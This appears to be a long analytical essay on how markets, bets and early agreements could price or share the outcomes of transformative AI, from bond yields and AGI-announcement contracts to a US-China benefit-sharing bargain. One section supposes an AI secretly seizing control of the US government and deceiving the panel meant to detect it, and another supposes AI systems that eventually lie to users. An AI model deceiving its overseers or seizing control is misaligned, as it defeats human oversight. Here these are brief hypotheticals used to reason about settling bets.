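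High AI share prices could therefore reflect fear of AI as well as confidence in it. Extinction risk reduces the premium, because the shares would be useless if humanity died out. The insurance is also incomplete, because the household can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet, and much of the gain may go to the owners of those.

Options offer a more concentrated bet. A trader might pay $5 for the right to buy a $100 share for $200 at any time in the next two years. If the share reaches $400, she makes $195, and if it stays below $200, she loses her $5. She has to be right about the timing as well as the technology, since listed options rarely last more than about three years.

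Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most when a cause most needs money. A foundation that funds AI safety research might think there is a 40% chance of fast AI progress, in which case each dollar would do three times as much good. It could put $10 million in a broad fund that will grow to $12 million either way, or in AI shares that will be worth $20 million if progress is fast and $6 million if slow. The AI shares are worth less on average, at $11.6 million. But because the foundation counts each dollar three times if progress is fast, the shares are worth more to it, with a weighted value of 27.6 million (0.4 × 3 × 20 + 0.6 × 6) compared with 21.6 million for the fund.

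The case for the shares weakens if the research field can't usefully spend $20 million, or if progress is so fast that the money arrives too late. A safety funder would also be in the awkward position of profiting when AI companies speed up, although its stake would usually be too small to influence them.

### What interest rates imply

A government bond pays a fixed sum in every future, so its price depends on what people expect money to be worth on average. Both doom and abundance make a future dollar worth less. If investors expected either, they would pay less for bonds, and interest rates would rise. This is the reasoning behind the claim by Chow and colleagues that low long-term rates are evidence against transformative AI arriving soon. A simple version of the standard formula for the real interest rate is

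r ≈ ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is impatience, δ the yearly chance of extinction, g the growth of consumption per person, and γ how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, g is 2%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is about 3%. Growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction, with ordinary growth, would raise it to 13%.

Halperin, one of the three economists, said in a March 2026 interview that the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what he would expect if investors believed in 30% growth. He thought a belief in 5% growth would be much harder to detect.

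A modest chance of an extreme outcome would also be hard to detect in bond yields. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years. A 30-year bond should lose a fifth of its price, which raises its yield by only about three-quarters of a percentage point. Long-term rates have risen by three points or more since the pandemic, for reasons that probably have little to do with AI. The bond market is therefore decent evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but only weak evidence that they dismiss it.

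People may also fail to act on their fears. Someone with $2 million to spend over 40 years might plan to spend $50,000 a year. If she learned that the world had a 50% chance of ending after five years, and she could move money between years at no cost, she would spend about $89,000 a year for the first five years and $44,000 a year after that. Under the same assumption as in the abundance example, the new plan is worth no more to her than a 4% raise. She might reasonably not bother, especially if a bank charged her to move the money.

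The most serious reply is that rates need not rise even if investors are rational and expect explosive growth. A paper by Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Everyone else fears losing their wages and wants safe savings, which pushes down the return on bonds. In the main version, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, households compete for wealth because it will determine their share of AI labor, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who gains and how, so whether rates rise or fall is much less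 certain than the simple formula suggests.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major AI models. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. This adds to the doubt about the simple formula, which predicts that yields should rise if faster progress means more growth or more danger.

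Taken literally, the formula implies that each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or almost 3 points in total, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also made a comparison similar to Hanson's. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same date both become worthless if money does, so a change in the chance of that can't affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did move for long-dated bonds, so something else must have changed as well.

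Maresca's explanation fits the falling yields, and so does the idea that AI makes wealthy people wealthier and they save most of the gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases.

The pattern may be unreliable. Over Andrews and Farboodi's longer windows, 30 trading days on each side of a release, the overall fall in yields was not statistically significant once they corrected for testing many bonds at once. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, leaving almost no effect overall.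 Perhaps investors care more about who will profit from AI than about how capable it is, or perhaps the release dates coincided with other news.

The level of rates is also hard to interpret. Thirty-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007 in May 2026, and analysts in Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* blamed inflation fears, expectations about the Federal Reserve and borrowing to build data centers. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) emphasized the US government's debt. Borrowing to build data centers can raise rates even if no investor expects catastrophe or a tenfold increase in growth.

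### What a ban would change

Banning explicit bets on AI would not stop people from betting on it. They could still delay repaying a mortgage or buy AI shares and options. Hanson thought that even refuge tickets would escape anti-gambling laws, because they are claims on a physical service. The principle that nobody should profit from an AI upheaval is not enough to justify a ban unless the government also intends to restrict shares and loans.

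Some people can use these substitutes more easily than others. A homeowner with a brokerage account can arrange most of these positions in an afternoon. A translator who rents and has $500 to spare can buy a few AI shares, but they may fall in the same year that she loses her work to AI. A contract on the milestone she fears would suit her better, but a ban would prevent her from buying one.

How much information the public would lose from a ban depends on the contract. A price on human extinction is nearly worthless as a forecast, so banning that contract would withhold almost nothing useful from the public. If a contract settles next year on a narrow milestone, and money will still be useful afterward, its price isn't distorted by the prospect of money losing its value, and traders give up little by waiting to be paid. That price is far easier to interpret than a bond yield, which also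 depends on inflation and the federal deficit.

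## Deciding who has won

People can interpret the price of a contract on a narrow milestone only if they will later agree on whether AI reached it. The growth bet that MacAskill and Moll joined in August 2026 comes about as close to that standard as any bet on transformative AI, because a single government statistic decides it. The parties still had to add several clauses to prevent unusual events from producing the wrong winner, and those clauses do not cover every case.

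### A bet on US growth

MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, for a total of $60,000. Moll staked $40,000 against them and Andrew Ho $200,000, for a total of $240,000. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier.

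Despite the title, no clause requires AI to have caused the growth, so a boom with some other cause would also count. But the parties avoid a dispute over the cause that economists might never settle.

Comparing output per person with its earlier peak prevents a recovery from counting as a boom. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 88 in a crash and rises to 102 a year later. That is growth of 16%, but output is only 2% above the old peak, so the fast-growth side doesn't win. The rule doesn't help when growth falls just short of the threshold. If output per person grew by 14% a year for six years, it would more than double, but MacAskill's side would still lose.

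The terms count only human beings in the population. Otherwise, output per person could fall just as the economy took off if statisticians began counting AI systems as people. But the clause doesn't cover a fall in the number of humans. If a disaster killed slightly more than 13% of Americans and automated factories kept total output unchanged, output per person would rise by 15% and the side betting on fast growth would win.

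Because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises its growth figures, the parties wait for its third estimate of a quarter if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%. Later revisions don't reopen the bet once it has settled, so the parties have accepted some risk of error in return for a definite end. For example, a first estimate of 14.4% for the last quarter of 2033 would settle the bet, even if the BEA raised it to 15.2% two months later.

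Moll and Ho can't collect before early 2034 if they win, but the fast-growth side could be paid sooner. If the figures for spring 2030 meet the condition, the bet settles that year. Early payment matters if the boom might soon make money less useful or ruin the people who owe it.

All payments rise with the US consumer price index. This protects the winners against inflation, but an extra dollar will still matter less to them once they are richer. The effect is small for a single year of 15% growth. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's spending, a bettor whose spending rose by 15% would break even at a probability of about 22%, compared with the 20% implied by the odds alone. The gap would be much wider for someone who expected the boom to continue.

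If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. The other four would take cash. The donation works like mission hedging, since the charity would receive the money when it may need it most.

The bettors have not put any money in escrow and rely instead on each other's reputations. If all $300,000 sat idle in escrow until early 2034, they would together give up about $130,000 in returns at 5% a year. They also split the wager into three separate bets between pairs, so MacAskill can collect from Moll whether or not Ho pays Albanie and Cohen. But Ho would owe $200,000 only if AI had greatly disrupted the economy, which might also have damaged his finances.

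If the parties dispute the result, or the BEA stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the parties have not chosen one. By the time they need an arbiter, each side will have a good idea of which candidates favor it, so they would have done better to choose the arbiter in August 2026, before either side knew this.

A harder problem is that GDP may be a poor measure of what AI does, because it mostly counts what people pay for. If a free AI system replaces a $200 consultation with a lawyer, measured output can fall even though people are better off. Statisticians also have to decide how much of a change in the price of AI services reflects better quality, and if growth is near 15%, that decision could determine who wins.

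### Betting on an announcement

No agency publishes a statistic on AGI, and forecasters often don't define it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, asks how anyone will grade the prediction "AGI 2027" in the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report rated two of its own ten predictions for the previous year as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and its policy is to judge a prediction with several conditions on all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. Lee contrasts it with the forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050. The 23-year gap may reflect both a disagreement about AI and a difference in what the two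 groups mean by AGI.

Kalshi and Polymarket avoid the problem by offering bets on what OpenAI will say. Kalshi's contract is available through the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, on a page titled *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* According to that page, "Yes" pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source for the outcome. On 3 April 2026, the prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

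Polymarket's contract for 2026 also accepts an announcement by an official OpenAI representative, and allows a consensus of credible reporting as evidence, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* recorded a price of 12 cents in early June 2026 and noted that the rules don't specify what happens if the sources conflict. An approved user proposes the result through a system called UMA, and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it. If the dispute escalates far enough, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the answer.

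Traders have put little money into contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. By June 2026, 504 traders had traded $78,000 on Polymarket's contract for 2026. The equivalent contract for 2025 attracted $358,000 before it expired, with "Yes" trading at about a tenth of a cent near the end, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025*. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. With so little money in the AGI contract, one determined buyer could probably move its price by several cents.

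The price would be hard to interpret even in a busy market, because OpenAI might announce AGI without having built it, or build it and not announce it. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and a 60% chance that OpenAI announces it if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't. She should value the contract at 40 cents (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2). Pavel thinks the chance of AGI is only 20%, but he puts the chance of an announcement at 80% if AGI arrives and 30% if it doesn't. He should also value the contract at 40 cents, so the two have no reason to trade even though they disagree greatly about AGI.

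OpenAI also has commercial reasons to announce AGI at a particular time, and its staff would know of the announcement before other traders. In August, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) that chief executive Sam Altman had given the end of 2026 as the date for AGI. The article argued that he needed to claim AGI before OpenAI went public the following year.

According to the same article, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that week that for many tasks, we could say we had already achieved AGI. His remark doesn't affect the OpenAI contracts, but a contract on an announcement by any company would need an arbiter to decide whether a claim limited to "many tasks" counts as an announcement.

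Even a benchmark score, which seems less ambiguous than a chief executive's wording, can be disputed. Nvidia said its AVO system had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. François Chollet, who created the test, replied that the company had completed only the public demonstration set, which did not amount to 100% on the benchmark. AVO also combined another company's model, Claude Opus 5, with added software for memory and supervision. Without that software, the model had scored about 30%. A contract that depends on a perfect score would therefore have to specify which games count and whether the model may use added software.

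### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The most valuable agreement to depend on the word "AGI" was a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer. Microsoft originally had rights only to technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. A declaration would have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models, so OpenAI had both the power to decide and a strong reason to decide early. The companies reportedly also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. An accountant could apply that test, but a very profitable chatbot might pass it, while a highly capable but unprofitable research system would fail.

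In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Less would also depend on such a declaration, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would still depend on the panel's verdict. The AGI arrangement ended in April 2026, according to Value the Markets' *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*.

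Event contracts need better wording at the start than OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement had, because the hundreds of strangers who hold them can't renegotiate a condition that has become awkward, as two companies can.

### Markets that settle themselves

For some questions there will be no statistic and no announcement. People may never learn whether an AI system is conscious, or whether a moratorium on data centers prevented a catastrophe. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying traders on such questions according to what a later trader believes. It works as follows:

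1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier estimates, adds what she knows herself and reports a new probability.
2. After each report, the market ends with some small fixed chance, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last trader's estimate takes the place of the true answer. The market pays earlier traders for moving the estimate closer to it and charges them for moving it away.
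4. The last few traders, whose number is k, get a flat fee.

Suppose the estimate that a moratorium prevented a catastrophe stands at 40%, and Nora raises it to 60%. If the final estimate is r, she receives

r × ln(0.6/0.4) + (1 − r) × ln(0.4/0.6),

multiplied by the size of the stakes, say $100. If the market ends at 80% she gains $24, and if it ends at 30% she loses $16. If she had left the estimate at 40% she would have received nothing either way.

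Nora might be tempted to exaggerate in her report for two reasons. The last trader will have seen the report, so exaggerating could pull the final estimate in her direction. She also earns more if she and the last trader are both confident than if both are unsure. The flat fees are meant to remove this temptation. The market scores Nora only if at least k people trade after her, so the last trader has a lot of information that she lacks, and that information outweighs her influence.

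The paper gives a formula for how large k must be. Suppose each trader has one private clue, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Then 45 people must trade after Nora for her to expect the final estimate to be within one percentage point of her honest view, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, 461 people must trade after her. With k at 45 and a 1% chance of ending after each report, the market would have 100 traders on average, and each would have a 64% chance of being scored.

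Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a trader earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational and don't mind risk, and that they all start from the same probability and differ only in the evidence they have seen since. It also assumes that, given the true answer, each trader's evidence is independent of the others'. These assumptions fit questions about AI poorly. Much of the disagreement about AI seems to come from different starting points, and people who follow the subject read the same papers and often the same few commentators, so their evidence isn't independent.

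There may also be nothing to tie the market's estimates to the truth, because no payment depends on whether the moratorium really prevented anything. The paper addresses one version of this problem, in which every trader simply repeats the previous estimate. Everybody then earns zero because nobody has improved on it, so traders would do better by being honest. But traders might instead treat the question as "Will informed people say that the moratorium prevented a catastrophe?" They would have plenty of private clues about that, such as what their colleagues think, and could earn just as much by sharing those. Nothing in the market would show which question they were answering. On the consciousness of AI, where opinion could drift far from the truth without anyone noticing, I expect traders would end up forecasting opinion.

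The last k places could be filled with trusted people to anchor the result, an option Srinivasan and colleagues mention. The result would then be only as good as those people's judgment, much as with a panel of arbiters. Srinivasan and colleagues also say the design still needs testing with real traders, and that tests of related schemes have given mixed results.

### Options on open-ended claims

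Some factual claims can never be settled. One example is the claim that somebody will build an AI system that never deceives its users. Nobody could prove this, because a system that has been honest so far might lie later, or disprove it, because someone might still build a better system.

An annual check doesn't reliably settle a bet that some AI system will never deceive anyone. Suppose every system eventually deceives someone, but there is always a new one that hasn't done so yet. The check would find an apparently honest system every year, even though the claim is false. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) uses a mathematical version of this example and proves that, for sufficiently complex claims, no computable payment rule can settle on the right answer in every case.

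They propose trading options instead. Suppose Nora pays Pavel 40 cents for a contract on the claim about honest AI. She has the right to exchange it for a contract on a system of her choice, or on a finite list of systems. Once she names a system, Pavel chooses a finite set of occasions on which to test it, perhaps 10,000 conversations. Nora gets $1 if the system was honest in all of them and nothing if it lied in any. Each choice narrows the open-ended claim until people can check what remains.

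The price now measures how likely Nora is to find a system that survives Pavel's tests, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. The contract is worth little to her if she is certain that an honest system will exist but has no idea how to recognize it, and it may be worth a lot if the claim is false but Pavel is bad at finding lies. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that to show something exists, you have to produce it. This requirement may even be an advantage for AI safety, since an honest system is not much use if nobody can identify it.

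The options don't help with vague words. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular flattering half-truth was deception. They also don't help with questions about consciousness or morality unless people can first break those questions into checkable facts.

### Betting on what later bettors will think

Hanson, who proposed the refuge tickets, and Joshua Fox, a writer on AI risk, made a bet designed to cope with both vague terms and an unrecognizable future. They disagreed about which kind of AGI would dominate first. Hanson expected emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers, because he thought copying a mind would be cheaper than designing one from scratch. Fox bet on any other kind.

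The bet comes due when machines with human-level general intelligence typically control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. The loser then owes the current value of $3,000 invested in a US stock fund on the day of the bet. Unlike the inflation adjustment in the growth bet, this compensates the winner for decades of waiting. The bettors soon added a paragraph to help classify borderline cases, based on whether the AGI is closer to a copy of the connections in one particular brain or to the algorithms in AI journals.

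The bet is void if its terms stop making sense. Hanson and Fox listed ways that could happen, such as it becoming too hard to say which devices control which others. They were honest about how little they could foresee, but the rule also gives the loser a reason to claim that the terms no longer make sense. A commenter under Hanson's post observed that the bet depends entirely on mutual good faith, which people in opposing ideological camps might not have.

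They bet at even odds, and opinion has since moved heavily toward Fox's side. Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, covers a later bet on the same subject. In October 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning, or odds of about 32 to 1 against him.

People could have bet on that shift itself. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox points out that after AGI the bettors may be dead or copied thousands of times, and money may mean nothing. He suggests betting on how people closer to the event will bet, assuming they will know more. One version would be to choose 20 younger people with good judgment now and ask them in 2040 which kind of AGI they expect first.

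Suppose a contract pays, in 2035, one cent for each percentage point of probability that such a panel assigns to emulations. Someone who now puts the chance at 30% should value the contract at about 30 cents, before discounting for the wait. She expects the panel to have more evidence than she does, but if she knew which way that evidence would point, she would already have changed her own estimate. The contract also settles while money is probably still useful.

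A panel may be better than a later market price for deciding who has won. If traders in 2035 expect money to lose its value after AGI, their prices will be distorted as today's prices are, and anyone who bets on those prices now will also be forecasting the distortion. Panel members' judgments avoid this distortion, though the members lose nothing by being careless.

### Trusting a verdict after AGI

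Fox's proposal and the self-resolving market both depend on later judges being better informed. After AGI, judges almost certainly would be better informed, but much of their information might come from the AI systems they were judging, or from whoever controlled those systems.

Suppose two people bet on whether an AI system will have secretly taken control of the US government by 2040, and a panel investigates that year and finds that it has not. An honest panel would report this if there had been no takeover, but also if the AI had taken control and deceived it. The finding is therefore very little help in settling the bet, however much the panel knows. Yudkowsky's terms for his bet with Caplan avoid this problem by basing the result on how things appear.

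Some verdicts are less vulnerable because people can check them against other evidence. If official figures showed that US output per person had risen by 15% in a year, people could compare them with their own bills and wages, and with electricity use or shipping records. An AI that could falsify all of these would have little reason to care about a $300,000 bet. Parties can also save evidence and name their judges before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the judges will find. A verdict on a moral question, which people might ask an AI system to settle, is harder to protect because there may be no outside record to compare it with.

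How far bettors can trust a verdict also depends on whom it helps. If the panel announced in 2040 that an AI *had* taken control, the bettors should probably believe it, because an AI that controlled the panel would have no obvious reason to allow the announcement.

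## Agreements to insure or share future wealth

Hanson and Fox bet because they disagreed about which kind of AGI would dominate first, but two people who agree on every probability can still gain from a deal if one is more afraid of ending up poor. In Forethought's March 2026 paper on early agreements, researcher Fin Moorhouse considers two situations, apart from deals that depend on a moral finding. The parties may not know how much wealth there will be after an intelligence explosion, or they may not know which of them will own it.

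### What a gamble is worth

Ruth paid $450 for insurance worth $300 on average because she is risk-averse. A person's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that she values as much as a gamble. The further this amount falls below the gamble's average payoff, the more she would pay to avoid the risk.

An even chance of ending up with 100 units of wealth or 10 is worth 55 units on average, and someone indifferent to risk would value it at that amount. Another person might care equally about every tenfold increase in her wealth, which is the case if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she already has. Economists call this logarithmic utility. The base-10 logarithms of 100 and 10 are 2 and 1, so the gamble's average utility is 1.5. Her certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount she values as much as the gamble, is 10^1.5, or about 31.6 units. She would accept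 a guaranteed 32 units instead of the gamble, even though that is 23 fewer than the gamble pays on average.

### Annie and Bob

In Moorhouse's example, Annie is indifferent to risk and Bob values wealth logarithmically. Each will have 100 units if total wealth grows and 10 if it doesn't, and both think the two outcomes are equally likely. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if total wealth grows and she will give him 8 if it doesn't.

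| | If wealth grows | If it doesn't | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 44 | 35.5 |

The deal creates no wealth. Bob loses 11 units on average and Annie gains them, but Bob is still better off by his own standards, because gaining 8 units when he has 10 matters more to him than losing 30 when he has 100.

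Bob pays a high price for his cover. Annie would break even at a price of 8 units, and his certainty equivalent would then be 40.7. He would accept any price up to about 44. If many people like Annie competed for his business, the price should fall toward 8, but if she were the only one, she could keep most of the gain.

If total wealth fails to grow, everyone is poor at once, including Annie, who insures Bob. Ruth's fire insurer doesn't have this problem, because lightning rarely strikes thousands of houses in one year. Annie would have only 10 units, so she can't promise Bob more than that, and the agreed deal would leave her with 2. If she valued wealth as Bob does, the deal would halve her certainty equivalent, to about 16. The best people to sell this insurance are probably those who plan to give their wealth away and expect the last unit to do about as much good as the first.

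Many people fear that AI will make the world richer and them poorer. To insure against this, they would need a contract that pays them if wealth grows, and AI's owners would be the natural people to provide it. In Chen's model, AI shares provide partial insurance, but a household that can't buy enough cover may prefer to block AI development even if a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Some opposition to AI might therefore fade if people could insure themselves against losing out from it. Chen warns in the preface that the proof works only if the model leaves out the risk of extinction.

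Taxes could also share some of the wealth after it is created. If output rose tenfold, a government that took a fifth of it and wasted half the proceeds could still hand out as much as the whole economy produces today. Unlike a contract, a tax doesn't have to be arranged in advance, but people who have lost their jobs would have to rely on a government that is still willing and able to tax AI's owners.

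### Shares in the stars

The growth in wealth might come from space. Moorhouse imagines permits to capture part of the Sun's energy, or titles to other stars. In his example, Beth pays Bill if governments have opened space resources to private ownership by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they haven't. Bill would value a thousandth star almost as much as his first, while Beth mostly wants to be sure of a comfortable life.

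Suppose both think the odds are even, and each puts $10,000 into escrow. If governments auction the stars, Bill gets the $20,000 and can buy twice as many as he could with his own stake. If they don't, Beth gets the $20,000 in a world where she is less likely to be rich.

Radio spectrum auctions are a precedent for auctions of this sort. People treated the idea as a joke when somebody first seriously proposed it. The first US spectrum auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions. A new phone company could have bet an established one that the auctions would happen, though Moorhouse isn't sure that anyone made such a bet.

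A government might instead give every citizen an equal claim to some stars. If those claims made up most of the world's wealth, a $10,000 stake would hardly matter, and Beth and Bill would have to promise each other part of a windfall that neither yet owns. A court would probably not enforce such a promise. If nobody could own or sell stars, Bill would have nothing to buy.

### Two great powers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggested that the United States and China should agree to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. They argued that each country would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of them.

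Moorhouse's 2026 paper gives a numerical example in which the United States and another country each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others, and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will be left with 1. Both value resources logarithmically and agree that the United States has probability p of winning.

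The logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so the race is worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. Their certainty equivalents are 10^(4p) and 10^(4(1−p)) units. Any division that gives each country more than its certainty equivalent is better for both than racing. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each has received that minimum:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

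| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If each country had an even chance of winning, each would accept as little as 1% of the total to avoid the gamble. The United States would accept an even split unless its chance of winning exceeded about 92%. At 99%, a deal is still possible, but the United States would insist on at least 91% of the total.

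### What the parties lose by waiting

The surplus tends to shrink as the countries learn who is ahead, even though neither can predict which way the odds will move. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance today and is equally likely to have a 70% or a 90% chance in a year. The surplus is 8,409 units now and will be either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685. The average is lower because a move toward certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal move toward even odds increases it. Moorhouse proves that this holds from any starting point.

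Jack Hirshleifer argued in a 1971 paper that better information about people's future incomes destroys opportunities to insure them. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017) trace the conventional view to that paper in *Risk sharing with private and public information*. According to *The Two Faces of Information*, public information weakens insurance between people but helps each of them prepare alone. For example, a country that learns early that it is losing an AI race could strengthen its defenses or look for allies.

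The fall in the surplus also overstates the loss from a short delay. Suppose the odds are even today, and by next year one country will have a 90% chance. The surplus will have fallen by more than a third, to 6,016 units, but there will still be 10,000 units to divide. If the countries then shared the surplus equally, the leader would get about 7,000 units and the other about 3,000. Neither knows today which it will be, and each would value that prospect as much as a certain 4,600. Signing now would give each 5,000, so each loses about 8% by waiting.

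The countries would lose far more if they waited until the race was over, because each would then face the original gamble, which is worth only 100 units to it. The case for agreeing early therefore depends mainly on how likely they are to miss their last chance to agree, and much less on how the terms would change if they waited.

The leader may still want to hold out for better terms. If the United States has an 80% chance and the countries would share the surplus equally whenever they signed, the United States would get about 5,800 units by signing today but values waiting a year at about 6,100. China would get about 4,200 by signing today and values waiting at less than 3,800. China could therefore offer the United States 350 extra units to sign immediately, which would leave both better off than waiting.

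### How much the parties dislike risk

The surplus would be quite different if the countries were more or less cautious. The table compares four attitudes to risk, assuming both countries have the same one. Economists measure these attitudes by relative risk aversion, where 0 means indifference to risk and 1 corresponds to logarithmic value.

| Relative risk aversion | Surplus at 50% | Surplus at 90% | Surplus at 99% |
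|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 0.5 | 4,900 | 1,763 | 193 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 9,800 | 6,016 | 879 |
| 2 | 9,996 | 9,989 | 9,900 |

More cautious countries gain more from the deal and can wait longer to make it. Countries that scored 2 could wait until one of them was 99% sure of winning and still have almost all the surplus left to share.

In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates of the coefficient of relative risk aversion from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they found an average of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Logarithmic value, which implies a coefficient of 1, is therefore a moderate assumption for ordinary people. But the estimates come from consumption data, and there is no good reason to think a government choosing between half the future and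 all of it would behave like a household choosing how much to save.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* also uses logarithmic value to argue that rivals should share a huge expansion of resources, but it says in a note that the assumption fails over vast ranges. The assumption implies that doubling an income of $100,000 matters exactly as much as doubling one of $100 million, but most people would care far more about doubling the smaller income. This flaw helps the case for sharing, since it suggests that a government with 5,000 units would care less about getting 10,000 than the formula implies. The essay also says that the value people place on power over others remains a problem. A government that wanted to dominate its rival, rather than just be rich, might reject an even split however large the total was.

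The two countries may also differ in their attitudes to risk. If the United States were indifferent to risk and China valued resources logarithmically, the United States would want slightly more than 5,000 units at even odds, and China would still accept anything above 100. They could agree on many divisions, all of which favor the country that minds risk less. Both governments therefore have a reason to appear less averse to risk than they are.

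### Hidden strengths

The political scientist James Fearon had already analyzed this kind of bargain in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If two states each have an even chance of winning $100 in a war that costs each of them $20, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each between $31 and $69. Risk aversion widens this range, so two risk-averse states can both prefer a bargain to war even if war costs nothing. But if each is certain it will win, each demands at least $80, and no split satisfies both.

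The great powers in Moorhouse's example could reach a deal even if both were quite overconfident. If each thought it had a 90% chance of winning, each would demand at least 3,981 units, so an even split would satisfy both. If they were equally overconfident, a deal would become impossible only when each put its own chance above about 92%. That limit falls to 70% with a risk aversion of 0.5, and if both powers are indifferent to risk, any overconfidence prevents a deal.

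Secrets are harder to deal with. Suppose China can make one final offer, but doesn't know whether the odds are even or a secret breakthrough has given the United States a 90% chance of winning. The United States would accept an offer of 4,000 units in either case, and China would keep 6,000. It would accept an offer of 101 only if there was no breakthrough. If there was one, the United States would refuse, and China would probably lose the race that followed.

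If China values resources logarithmically, it should make the generous offer unless it thinks the chance of a secret breakthrough is below about 6%. If it is indifferent to risk, that threshold rises to about 44%. If China made the low offer and the breakthrough was real, the two countries would race, although both would have preferred a deal.

American officials could tell China about a breakthrough, but they would have the same reason to claim one they hadn't made. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "blustering" from St. Petersburg, and the warning did little to change their minds.

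Inspections might settle the question, but a country could lose its lead by showing its rival how it got ahead. Inspections may also reduce safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes knowledge of a rival's progress as an information hazard, because it can lead competitors to spend less on safety. The countries may therefore need to exchange enough information to agree on the odds without revealing much about how their systems work.

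### If the total isn't fixed

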